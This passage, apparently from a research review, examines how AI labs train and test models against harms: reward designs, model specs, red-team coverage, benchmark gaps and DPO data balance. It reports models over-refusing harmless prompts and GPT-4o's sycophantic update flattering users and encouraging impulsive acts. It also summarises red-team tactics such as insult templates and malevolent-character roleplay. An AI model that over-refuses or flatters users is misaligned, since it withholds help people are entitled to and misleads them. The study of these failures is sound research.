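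In a variant with weights set by hand, an ideal answer earned 1 point, an acceptable answer with flaws of style earned a third of a point, and an answer with disallowed content lost 1 point. If the grader assigns a 75% probability that a refusal is ideal and a 25% probability that it has a flaw of style, the refusal earns about 0.83 points.

The researchers then compared three models on 283 prompts that a model should answer and 70 that it should refuse. They judged the responses themselves, without knowing which model had produced them. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so it is high only if both are.

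| Training | No disallowed content | Did not over-refuse | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The model trained with rules had the best balance, but the one trained on human labels was the safest. The helpful-only model would also do worse in difficult use than its F1 score suggests. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT, the team's automatic test found no disallowed content in 69% of the helpful-only model's answers, compared with 96% for the model trained with rules and 99.8% for the one trained on human labels.

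The experiment compared two ways of getting the same policy into a model. The human annotators also had detailed guidelines, knew the policy and had labelled similar prompts for several months, so they weren't relying on intuition alone. Even so, their labels did not convey all of the policy to the model.

### A gap in detailed instructions

The first model trained on those human labels refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation. The annotators had followed their instructions, which asked for diverse answers to each prompt. But Mu and colleagues had not specified how often the answers to a harmless prompt should include a bad refusal, and only a third of those prompts had one. As a result, refusals appeared as good examples three times as often as they appeared as bad ones. The reward model gave needless refusals almost the same score as helpful answers.

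Safety comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's data, but they were enough to cause a problem. The team repaired the data by hand, replacing one weaker answer to each harmless prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. The human-label results in the table come from the repaired data.

Models trained on Anthropic's and OpenAI's data sets both over-refused, even though Anthropic's workers had no definition of harm and OpenAI's annotators had a detailed one. In both cases, raters had seen too few examples in which refusing was wrong. Guidelines therefore have to cover which comparisons raters see as well as how to judge them.

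Rule-based rewards avoid this gap because the grader penalises any needless refusal the model produces. They can still miss harms outside the policy, and the experimental policy covered only four areas. A rule was not always enough even for a harm it named, since the model refused self-harm requests in a poor style until the team included more such prompts in training.

### Grading the answer instead of the request

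OpenAI's earlier rules mostly sorted requests into those to answer and those to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* shows how this can fail. The o3 model gave full technical details when a user asked, in neutral engineering language, how to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, but it refused when a request for the same information sounded slightly more suspicious.

OpenAI rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour for GPT-5. The test used to be whether the user was seeking "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing, and is now whether the answer would make harm materially easier to carry out. For example, the model may now give a broad account of how car thieves work, but not a usable procedure. It should still refuse if the user states a clear intention to harm someone.

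The reward for an answer is its helpfulness multiplied by its safety, each scored from 0 to 1. A dangerous procedure that scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety gets a reward of 0. A bare refusal that scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets 0.1, while a safe answer with useful alternatives might score 0.7 and 1 and get 0.7. Because the safety score can fall between 0 and 1, a mild violation lowers the reward less than a severe one.

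OpenAI tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, of which 67% concerned illicit behaviour, 14% hate, 10% sensitive information and 9% erotic content. It compared two experimental models that differed only in safety training. It also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differed from o3 in many ways.

In the controlled pair, safe-completion training maintained or improved safety in most categories. It helped most on ambiguous requests about illicit behaviour and openly malicious requests for hateful content. Safety fell slightly on openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour, though OpenAI thinks the extra failures were probably less severe. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 in all four categories, and its overall safety rate was 9 points higher on ambiguous prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. Some of that difference may come from GPT-5 being more capable.

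On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two models in the controlled comparison were equally safe, and the one trained with safe completions was more helpful. A grader rated the potential harm as moderate or high in 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers to these prompts, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

The main safety grader applied OpenAI's own policy for each category, so it could not detect a harm that the policy overlooked. As a check, OpenAI asked people to judge answers to 2,000 prompts without showing them the policy, much as Anthropic had done in 2022. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, and 87% of those from the refusal-trained model. These reviewers judged only illicit behaviour, so their ratings support the results for that category. The results for hate, erotic content and sensitive information rest on OpenAI's definitions. "Sensitive information"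 also combines personal data leaks, political manipulation and defamation, so the overall result could improve even if one of them got worse.

### Published rules and published reasons

Anthropic and OpenAI now publish long descriptions of how their models should behave, but differ in how much they leave to judgement. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally favour good judgement over strict rules, because rules "often fail to anticipate every situation". They reserve absolute prohibitions for a few cases, such as helping to create biological weapons or child sexual abuse material. They also expect a model to generalise better if it understands the reasons for a rule.

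For most other harms, the document lists factors to weigh, including how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it would affect, whether they consented and whether the information is freely available. By this reasoning, Claude can probably tell a user which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, since most people who ask are curious or careful, but should be more hesitant to give step-by-step instructions for making toxic gas. The document also lists 13 forms of excessive caution, including misreading a request as harmful because of "superficial features", which would cover the refusals triggered by identity terms.

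OpenAI's Model Spec has more explicit rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes hard rules that no user can override, defaults that users can change, and criteria for unclear cases. Short examples show a good and a bad answer to the same prompt. In one, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the bad answer begins by demanding an ethical justification. OpenAI argues that no model, however intelligent, can work out correct behaviour from "be helpful and safe" alone, because people disagree about the values involved. Explicit rules at least give people something definite to dispute and revise. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) summarises an August 2026 update that clarified the rules on relationships with teenage users and on questions with false premises.

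Detailed guidelines still need interpretation. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) says the Model Spec has a more explicit hierarchy and clearer rule headings than Claude's constitution, but does not treat it as a source of uniquely correct verdicts. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes two remedies modelled on American law: a procedure for clarifying vague rules, and limits on how an AI judge may interpret them. It accepts that some ambiguity reflects a legitimate trade-off.

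Neither published document is a complete set of rater guidelines. OpenAI writes that the Model Spec does not include every internal policy distinction. Askell and colleagues mention narrower guidelines, such as where to draw the line on medical, legal and psychological advice, and say that Anthropic may use some of these mainly in training without publishing them widely. Specialised advice had the lowest non-compliance rate of any category in the comparison by Li and colleagues. Without seeing the narrower guidelines, outsiders can't easily tell whether a model's answer in this category reflects a gap in the guidelines or a deliberate decision.

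### Do clear boundaries help a model recover?

If explicit rules make a harm easier to learn, models might also correct themselves more readily after breaking those rules. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where a model recovered by giving a safe answer after an unsafe one. They studied 597 conversations in which master's students attacked Minerva-7B, a small chat model trained largely for Italian. Of the five harm categories with enough data, recovery was stronger for violent crimes, non-violent crimes and hate than for indiscriminate weapons and privacy.

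Sorokoletova and colleagues conjecture that the categories with stronger recovery have more explicit policy boundaries. They did not test this, and they call the results preliminary. The ranking of categories also depends on which version of Llama Guard labelled the answers. Minerva's runs of unsafe answers on hate averaged 1.25 turns with the smaller version, the shortest of the five categories, but 2.63 turns with the larger one, the longest.

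Weapons are also an odd example of a vague boundary, since help with biological weapons is one of Anthropic's few absolute prohibitions. To test directly whether explicit rules make the difference, researchers could train copies of one model on the same prompts and answers, with labels from raters who had explicit rules for some categories and only a general instruction for the rest. They could then swap the categories in a second run.

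## Which harms do red teams and benchmarks look for?

Guidelines tell raters how to judge an answer, but raters only see answers to prompts that someone thought to write. Many of these prompts come from red-teaming. If the red team never thinks of a harm, no preference pairs cover it, and later tests may not reveal the gap because their writers can overlook the same harm.

### What 324 crowdworkers tried

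Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) is one of the few large published records of a search for harms. It describes 38,961 attacks by 324 American crowdworkers. Anthropic asked them to make an AI assistant say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things" and gave a few example topics, but let them choose their own. Workers picked the more harmful of two replies, as in the Helpful and Harmless data. Anthropic trained its harmlessness reward model on the choices from 17,739 of these attacks, all of which targeted the same 52-billion-parameter model.

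To find out what the workers had targeted, reviewers tagged each attack in a random sample of 1,000 with up to two of 20 topics. The most common were discrimination, hate speech and offensive language, violence, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying, and bullying. Less common topics included child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation, terrorism and animal abuse.

Salience probably explains part of this order, because insults come readily to mind when someone asks for offensive output. Severity can't explain it, since terrorism is worse than offensive language. Working conditions may have mattered too. Most workers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, and some saved time with a template that asked for an insulting term, starting with a given letter, for some group. Anthropic also encouraged workers to stay within their own tolerance for upsetting material, which was sensible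 but may have reduced the number of attacks about child abuse or suicide. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks, so a few workers' habits had a large effect on the data.

Some kinds of attack were missing from the data set. The models had learned from Python code, but Ganguli and colleagues found no attempts to make them write a malicious program. Anthropic's own staff discovered that the model would produce offensive text if they asked it to play a malevolent character, a type of attack they also describe as missing. The workers' knowledge was another limit, since someone who knows no chemistry can ask for a drug recipe but can't reliably tell which of two recipes is more dangerous.

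### Did the reward model take some risks less seriously?

Harandizadeh, Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *Risk and Response in Large Language Models*, used the same attacks to examine how the reward model scored different risks. Crowdworkers had tagged only 742 of the 38,961 transcripts by topic, so the researchers used a clustering program to sort the full set by content. It found 38 topics and left 11,365 transcripts unassigned. They then matched the topics by hand to five risk areas from Do-Not-Answer, a set of prompts that a responsible model should decline, and checked the result against the crowdworkers' tags.

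The sorting agreed well with the tags for three areas and poorly for the other two: misinformation, and harms from the interaction itself, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The researchers dropped those two areas, which removed 3,579 transcripts, including a group of 311 about suicide. That left 24,017:

| Risk area | Transcripts | Share | Attacks given the top success rating |
|---|---|---|---|
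| Malicious use | 12,397 | 52% | 28% |
| Discrimination and hate | 9,907 | 41% | 21% |
| Information hazards | 1,713 | 7% | 18% |

Information hazards can include any private or safety-critical information, but all 1,713 transcripts came from a single topic, requests for personal data such as home addresses.

The published data give each transcript a harmlessness score, which is the lowest score the reward model gave any of the assistant's replies. Harandizadeh and colleagues compared only attacks that the workers had rated very successful. On average, the reward model scored information hazards as less harmful than the other two risks, though its scores for them varied more. The researchers also trained a second model to predict the score from a transcript's text. When they applied it to 667 Do-Not-Answer prompts, it again rated information hazards the least harmful.

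They then sent those 667 prompts to five chat models from 2023: GPT-4, ChatGPT, Llama 2, ChatGLM and Vicuna. The models mostly refused malicious and hateful prompts or disputed their premises, but they answered most information-hazard prompts with some form of "I don't know". GPT-4 did this for 77% of them and refused 21%. Harandizadeh and colleagues regard this response as less strict than a refusal, because a model that only lacks the information might provide it if it had it. They also tried two jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) on three of the models. All three complied more often with information-hazard prompts than with other kinds of prompts.

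It would be easy to conclude that the models were lax about personal data because the red team had supplied so few examples. The study doesn't establish this, for several reasons:

- "I don't know" is the right answer to a question about a stranger's passport number, and Do-Not-Answer counts it as safe. A model that complies may simply invent a number. Ganguli and colleagues found that some of the addresses in the transcripts were neither real nor accurate, so the workers may have had good reason to consider those replies less harmful.
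- Because rewards are only meaningful between answers to the same prompt, the reward model could give every answer about personal data a high score and still strongly prefer a refusal. The researchers did not measure the gap between refusing and complying on the same prompt.
- Of the five chat models, Harandizadeh and colleagues link only Llama 2 to Anthropic's data. Vicuna had no reinforcement learning from human feedback at all, although it learned from ChatGPT conversations.

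In the study's open-ended search, workers made about seven attacks involving malicious use for every one involving an information hazard. To test whether this imbalance matters, researchers have to change the amount of data for one harm while keeping everything else the same.

### Gaps in the benchmarks

Benchmarks could compensate for a red team's gaps if their writers looked for the harms it missed. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to sort the prompts from ten earlier safety data sets into 44 harm categories. Fraud, sexual content, system intrusion and social stereotypes were heavily overrepresented, while self-harm, violations of privacy and crimes against animals were underrepresented. There were about a third as many prompts on self-harm as on fraud. Self-harm and animal abuse were also uncommon in Anthropic's red-team data, so combining data sets does not necessarily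 fill the gaps.

SORRY-Bench tested more than 50 models with the same number of prompts in every category. Nearly all the models refused most requests involving harassment, but only Gemini 1.5 Flash consistently refused to give legal advice, a category that few earlier data sets included. Less testing may have led to less training, but developers may also have decided that models should give legal advice.

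Zeng, Yang and colleagues, in *AIR-BENCH 2024*, extracted risks from eight government frameworks in the European Union, the United States and China, and from 16 company policies. They grouped these into 45 categories and checked how many of them three leading benchmarks included:

| Benchmark | Categories included | Share of 45 | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI | 23 | 51% | Fraud, adult content, privacy |
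| HarmBench | 12 | 26% | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| SALAD-Bench | 32 | 71% | Toxic content, defamation, unfair portrayals of groups |

Of the 45 categories, 21 appeared in at most one of the three benchmarks. All three omitted automated decision-making, non-consensual nudity, discouraging people from taking part in democracy, unfair market practices and discrimination based on protected characteristics. Some of these omissions follow from how people write benchmarks. A benchmark made up of requests that a model should refuse can't test for biased answers to legitimate requests, such as a bank's request to assess loan applicants.

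These percentages are based only on whether a benchmark includes a category, so a few prompts can count as much as several hundred. The list of 45 also reflects the concerns of three jurisdictions, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge.

SALAD-Bench has the widest coverage partly because it combines eight public data sets, including Anthropic's harmlessness data and its red-team attacks. The topics that crowdworkers chose in 2022 therefore helped determine what a leading benchmark tested in 2024. HEx-PHI and SALAD-Bench also took some of their categories from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta, so they test those companies' models partly on the companies' own lists of harms.

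### How testing and training reinforce each other

A lab usually begins with a list of harms and writes test prompts for each. When a model fails some of the prompts, the lab adds similar examples to the training data, and the next model does better. Once the scores approach 100%, the lab writes harder prompts about the same harms. A harm that is not on the list is never scored, so nobody has a reason to collect data about it, and models can keep producing it as often as before while the lab's results improve year after year.

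The labs' documents show parts of this loop. After finding the regressions in how Claude Fable 5 discusses suicide and self-harm, Anthropic began working to address them when training future models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, describes tests called Production Benchmarks. Recent models were scoring close to the maximum on OpenAI's earlier tests for the same categories, so OpenAI built the new ones from difficult conversations that its existing models had handled imperfectly.

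Using the same kind of material for training and testing can also make progress look broader than it is. OpenAI used attacker models to write jailbreaks for both its training data and its tests. To check that GPT-6 Astra had learned to resist more than familiar attacks, OpenAI took half of the test prompts from an attacker that had contributed nothing to training. Astra withstood 97% of the attacks in the high-risk biology test, compared with 6% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because OpenAI had instructed the attackers to defeat earlier GPT models. The separate attacker is a good check on whether Astra can resist new attacks in the three areas tested, biology, violence and cybersecurity, but it can't reveal harms outside them.

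### Harms that build up over a conversation

Most of the crowdworkers' conversations with Anthropic's models lasted one to four turns. That is long enough to elicit an insult or dangerous instructions, but some harms develop more slowly, such as those from sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Weeks of agreement could strengthen a delusion or draw someone away from friends and family, even though a single encouraging reply may be harmless.

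On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explains what the company had failed to test:

- It had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec explicitly discouraged the behaviour.
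- Its researchers were studying emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process.
- The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harms by malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health.

Some expert testers had reported that the model felt "slightly" off. OpenAI released it anyway, because its other tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it.

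The update had also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Training on people's approval therefore probably made sycophancy worse, and OpenAI had no test in place to catch it. The company wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

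Protections that work at the start of a conversation can also weaken as it gets longer. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) gives the example of a model that correctly suggests a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but offers a harmful answer after many more messages. In another example, a user who has not slept for two nights feels invincible and says he can drive around the clock. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT might encourage him by responding with curiosity. A test built on harmful requests would miss this problem because he asks for nothing dangerous.

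On 27 October 2025, almost six months after its account of the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that its standard safety tests for all future models would cover emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide. It estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and that 0.15% showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Although these estimates were equal, OpenAI had been training its models not to give self-harm instructions since early 2023, more than two years before it added emotional reliance to its standard tests.

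OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares ChatGPT's default model before and after an October update aimed at these problems. The figures are the shares of answers that did not violate OpenAI's policies:

| Test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health (new test) | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance (new test) | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |
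| Non-violent illicit behaviour | 72.0% | 80.0% |
| Threatening hate | 78.0% | 79.1% |
| Extremism | 93.3% | 92.5% |

The two new tests show by far the largest gains, which suggests that a model's handling of a neglected harm can improve quickly once a lab works on it. The size of the gains is less certain, because OpenAI built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which lowered the August scores, and because it used an AI grader to apply its own policies.

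The failure rate on the automated test for emotional reliance fell by about 95%, but clinicians who reviewed answers to difficult conversations of this kind found only 42% fewer undesirable answers than from GPT-4o. The two figures are not directly comparable because the clinicians' review used different conversations and a different older model for comparison. However, OpenAI had already described GPT-5 as better than GPT-4o at avoiding emotional reliance, so using GPT-4o as the baseline should, if anything, have made the clinicians' figure larger.

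### What the labs test in 2026

The tests have since become much broader. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used conversations about self-harm and violence in which the danger is clear only from the whole exchange. It also ran separate tests for users under 18, covering risks such as emotional reliance and eating disorders, and checked what the model does with software as well as what it says. OpenAI's earlier system card for GPT-5.6 includes mental health tests with simulated difficult users and a forecast of policy violations based on a simulated release.

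Anthropic uses single requests and longer conversations to test its models on topics from its usage policy, user wellbeing, and bias and integrity. The two formats can give different results. Claude Mythos 5.1 responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. In another test, Anthropic has a model take over partway through a conversation that an older Claude model may have handled poorly. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1.

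Testing for a harm can reveal that a model has got worse, but it doesn't guarantee improvement. When OpenAI compared its voice model GPT-Live-1 with the previous voice system, the score for illicit behaviour improved from 0.74 to 0.97, while the score for emotional reliance worsened from 0.88 to 0.82.

Many of these newer tests still depend on failures that somebody has already noticed. Anthropic continues conversations from its older models, and for GPT-5.1 OpenAI used very long conversations that began with bad replies from earlier models. Such tests would include a new kind of gradual harm only after a model had shown it. In its May 2025 post, OpenAI accepted that it would sometimes learn about subtle problems from real use before its tests covered them.

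### Should severe harms get more attention?

Labs have good reason to examine some harms more closely than others. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, so it strengthened its safeguards. A failure of those safeguards could affect far more people than an insulting joke would.

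OpenAI gave similar reasons for its priorities in mental health. Its first safeguards focused on acute self-harm. It then turned to psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms, and because its work on suicide already covered depression at its most acute. The clinicians it consulted supported this choice.

Giving each category the same number of prompts isn't neutral either. If a benchmark divides fraud into three categories and leaves self-harm as one, fraud gets three times as many prompts. But Xie and colleagues argue that failures in neglected categories can be just as severe as those in popular ones, and self-harm is a convincing example.

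The argument from severity is strongest when a lab has compared the harms. Nobody made this comparison in 2022, when crowdworkers chose their own topics and wrote many more attacks about offensive language than about terrorism. OpenAI's neglect of emotional reliance is less clear. The company says personal advice was not a primary focus at the time and that it had seen less of this use a year earlier. Its priorities may once have been reasonable and then become outdated, which is hard to notice without measuring the harms that seem minor.

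Measuring a harm usually takes much less work than training a model to avoid it. Low severity may therefore justify less training against a harm, but it is a weaker reason to leave the harm untested. To find harms that no list includes, Ganguli and colleagues suggest giving red teams both a taxonomy to work through and the freedom to explore. Their reviewers could choose from 20 topics but still tagged many attacks as "Other".

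## Does a harm with more training data end up better suppressed?

The harms that people think of when they write prompts tend to get the most preference pairs, while others, such as information hazards in Anthropic's red-team data, get few. If models learn less about harms with fewer pairs, a lab could fix much of the unevenness by collecting more data on those harms. The most detailed figures by category show some link between the amount of data and how well a harm is suppressed, but with large exceptions. Changing the order of training also lowered harmful response rates substantially with no new pairs.

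### How a category's share affects training

DPO minimises the average loss over all preference pairs. A pair's loss is small when the model clearly favours the chosen answer over the rejected one, and large when it favours the rejected one. Grouping the pairs by harm category gives

$$L = \sum_k p_k L_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of pairs in category $k$ and $L_k$ is the average loss on those pairs. Each training step adjusts the model to lower $L$, so a category influences the step in proportion to its share. A category with 27.4% of the pairs starts with about 21 times the influence of one with 1.3%. The same reasoning applies to a reward model, which also minimises an average over pairs.

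If the training data has no preference pairs for a harm, the loss has no term for it, so the model could get worse on that harm without raising the loss. Training on other harms may still help, though perhaps only partly, as *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found for models that process images. Copyright may be a neglected category. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) left copyright prompts out of a safety test because even fully safety-trained models did badly on them. The paper suggests that its own training prompts probably included few good copyright prompts.

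A category's influence also changes during training, because DPO concentrates on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues give each pair's weight as

$$w = \sigma(\hat r_{\text{rejected}} - \hat r_{\text{chosen}})$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward implied by the model's own probabilities. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, which falls to about 0.05 once the model ranks the pair correctly by a reward margin of three points. Suppose the model has reached that margin on a category with 27.4% of the pairs but has learned nothing yet about one with 1.3%. The larger category then has only about twice the influence of the smaller one, and at a margin of four points it has less. A rare harm should therefore be learned late, and may be learned poorly if training stops early.

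Older work on image and text classifiers supports this. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, weighting errors on one class up to 256 times as heavily as errors on the other. The weighting affected the results early in training, but its effect faded as training continued. In a similar experiment with the language model BERT, the effect took more than 100 passes through the data to fade, whereas developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four. Preference training is also usually short, so a category's share of the training data is more likely to matter.

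Removing examples had a more lasting effect than changing their weights. When Byrd and Lipton deleted part of one class, the network assigned more images to the other class, and giving the remaining examples extra weight did not correct this. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reached the same result on the same image dataset. This is probably because a smaller class also has less variety, which extra weight can't add. For harms, this suggests that 100 varied pairs about fraud would suppress it better than ten pairs that each count ten times.

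A harm with few training pairs can benefit from pairs about a more common harm. Pairs about fraud and pairs about hate, for example, usually both favour a refusal or a safe alternative. Minority opinions don't get this help when they conflict with the majority's. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) found that DPO made two small models increasingly favour the majority's answers, while their ranking of the minority's preferred answers started out wrong and got worse. The two groups wanted different answers, so learning from one undid learning from the other.

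### Eleven categories compared

Kumar and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. Their three models started with the built-in safeguards removed, so most of the safe behaviour had to come from the preference pairs, which the team drew from a cleaned set of 10,931. GPT-4o-mini sorted the training prompts into eleven harm categories taken from OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies, plus a group for prompts that were not clearly harmful. It sorted the test prompts from AdvBench, SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI in the same way.

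The table gives the harmful response rates for all three models together. The last column is for a different training method, which orders the pairs from easy to hard.

| Harm category | Share of test prompts | Share of training prompts | Harmful after standard DPO | Harmful after ordered training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 17.3% | 27.4% | 7.1% | 1.4% |
| Illegal activity | 24.8% | 26.1% | 21.6% | 2.6% |
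| Physical harm | 11.4% | 12.2% | 8.3% | 1.9% |
| Other, or not clearly harmful | 4.4% | 10.6% | 51.8% | 32.1% |
| Privacy violation | 3.4% | 10.0% | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| Economic harm | 7.6% | 3.4% | 32.6% | 8.2% |
| Fraud and deception | 6.4% | 2.5% | 36.2% | 4.5% |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 11.8% | 2.1% | 24.2% | 3.8% |
| Sexual content (adult) | 3.9% | 2.1% | 19.3% | 9.3% |
| Political campaigning | 3.9% | 1.7% | 43.5% | 15.0% |
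| Professional advice (unqualified) | 3.2% | 1.3% | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| Child sexual abuse | 1.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

After standard DPO, the categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts had a combined harmful response rate of 29.7%, compared with 16.5% for the rest. The 16.5% includes prompts that were not clearly harmful. Without them, the rate is 13.8%, so the models gave harmful answers about twice as often in the rare categories.

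A rank correlation uses every category instead of splitting them at 5%. To calculate it, rank the eleven named categories by their share of training prompts and again by their harmful response rate, then take the difference $d$ between each category's two ranks:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A value of −1 would mean that a category with more data always had a lower rate, and 0 would mean no consistent relationship. Hate ranks highest for data and second lowest for harm, so its rank difference is 9, which adds 81 to the sum of squared differences. Professional advice and political campaigning each add 64. The sum is 293.5 and $n(n^2-1)$ is 1,320, so the correlation is about −0.33, which is weak and could easily arise by chance with only eleven categories.

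Leaving out child sexual abuse changes the correlation to −0.78. This category ranks lowest for both data and harm, so its rank difference is 0 and removing it doesn't change the sum. But removing it reduces $n$ to 10 and $n(n^2-1)$ to 990, which makes the correlation much stronger. Adding the prompts that were not clearly harmful weakens the correlation to about −0.20.

A correlation that depends this much on one category is poor evidence that the amount of training data alone determines how well a harm is suppressed. Excluding child sexual abuse would be reasonable if the models already refused such requests before the new training, but nobody has published the figures needed to check this.

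### Why some categories break the pattern

Child sexual abuse had the least training data, probably fewer than 70 of the roughly 7,400 pairs in each run, yet the trained models gave no harmful answers in this category. The starting models may already have refused these requests, because stripping out a model's safeguards may not remove all of them. Before training, the three models gave harmful answers to about 85% of the test prompts on average, but this category made up only 1.8% of the test, so refusing every prompt in it would have had little effect on that average.

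The starting model affects overall results. When Kumar and colleagues applied standard DPO to the original versions of the three models, which still had their safeguards, harmful response rates on SORRY-Bench ended between 5% and 7%, compared with 18% to 35% for the stripped versions.

The category table has no rates from before training, so it can't show suppression. Kumar and colleagues tested the untrained models on the same three benchmarks and could work out the missing rates by sorting those models' answers into the same categories.

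Illegal activity is an exception in the other direction. It had 26.1% of the training prompts, but the models still gave harmful answers to 21.6% of its test prompts. Privacy had less than half as much training data, and its rate of harmful answers was 9.8%. This may be because illegal activity is a broad category that includes theft, drug dealing and smuggling, which have little in common apart from being illegal. If 20 kinds of crime shared the data equally, each would get about 1.3% of all training prompts, the same share as professional advice.

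A category can also have the same name in training and testing but contain different requests. Kumar and colleagues found that a simple classifier could tell training prompts from test prompts almost perfectly. Some of that difference may be only style, but even if a large share of the training data covers illegal activity, little of it may cover the particular crimes in the test.

Unclear boundaries are another possible cause. The models had their highest rate, 51.8%, on prompts that GPT-4o-mini had labelled as other or not clearly harmful, although these made up more of the training data than privacy did. Rates were also high for professional advice and political campaigning, where a model can legitimately answer many requests. The judge's threshold for harm may differ from that of the people who labelled the pairs.

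The rare categories with the highest rates therefore often have two disadvantages, little data and an uncertain boundary. The table doesn't show how much each contributes. Malware and adult sexual content offer a partial comparison because each had 2.1% of the training prompts. After standard DPO, the rate for sexual content (19.3%) was slightly better than the rate for malware (24.2%). But the ordered method cut the malware rate by 84% and the sexual content rate by only 52%, so the two harms were not equally easy to reduce even with equal amounts of data.

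### How many pairs contain a lesson about safety?

The number of preference pairs in a dataset can overstate how much a model can learn from it. Kumar and colleagues started with 92,840 pairs, 43,452 from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 from single-turn conversations in HH-RLHF. They used GPT-4o-mini to label each answer safe or unsafe, then kept only the pairs with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one, which left 11.8% of the total.

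In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the chosen answers were unsafe. In the HH-RLHF subset, 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe. These figures can give the impression that most labels were the wrong way round, and Kumar and colleagues do call the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF "effectively inverted". Combining their percentages with the share of pairs they kept gives a different picture:

| Type of pair | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF, single-turn |
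|---|---|---|
| Chosen safe, rejected unsafe (kept) | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Both unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Both safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Chosen unsafe, rejected safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Truly inverted pairs were rare in both sources. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the usual problem was that both answers were harmful and the label only identified the less harmful one. This happened because Ji and colleagues generated prompts designed to involve minor, moderate and severe harm, and collected the answers from Llama base models fine-tuned on 52,000 general instructions rather than from chat models.

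Many of the HH-RLHF pairs with two safe answers are probably not mistakes, because in the helpfulness data the rejected answer is less useful but needn't be unsafe. The harmlessness data has only about 42,000 conversations, many with several turns, so at least several thousand of the 49,388 single-turn pairs must concern helpfulness, and probably many more. Kumar and colleagues do not report the split, so the 87.2% can't be used as an error rate for the harmlessness labels.

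Some pairs do reward the wrong behaviour. In one, a user asks for Senator Elizabeth Warren's home address. The rejected answer is a polite refusal, and the chosen one is "Sure, what's your question?" A safety judge could call both answers safe because the chosen one doesn't reveal the address, but the pair still trains the model to prefer an apparent offer of help to a refusal. The judge also tends to call harmful answers safe, which may make the 87.2% somewhat too high.

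The cleaning may also have changed each category's share of the data. The judge's policy covered dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment. It did not name political campaigning or professional advice, so the judge may have rated harmful answers on those subjects as safe and discarded the pairs. Kumar and colleagues published category shares only for the cleaned data. To measure how much data it has on a harm, a lab should therefore count the pairs that contrast a safe answer with an unsafe one, both before and after any filtering.

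### Changing the order of the pairs

Kumar and colleagues' main aim was to test whether DPO works better when a model sees easy pairs first. Their method, Staged-Competence, works as follows:

1. The untrained model answers every training prompt. A small language model converts this answer, the chosen answer and the rejected answer into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar when texts have similar meanings.
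2. Each pair gets a score equal to the similarity between the model's answer and the chosen answer, minus the similarity between the model's answer and the rejected one. A high score means that the model already answers much as it should, so the pair is easy.
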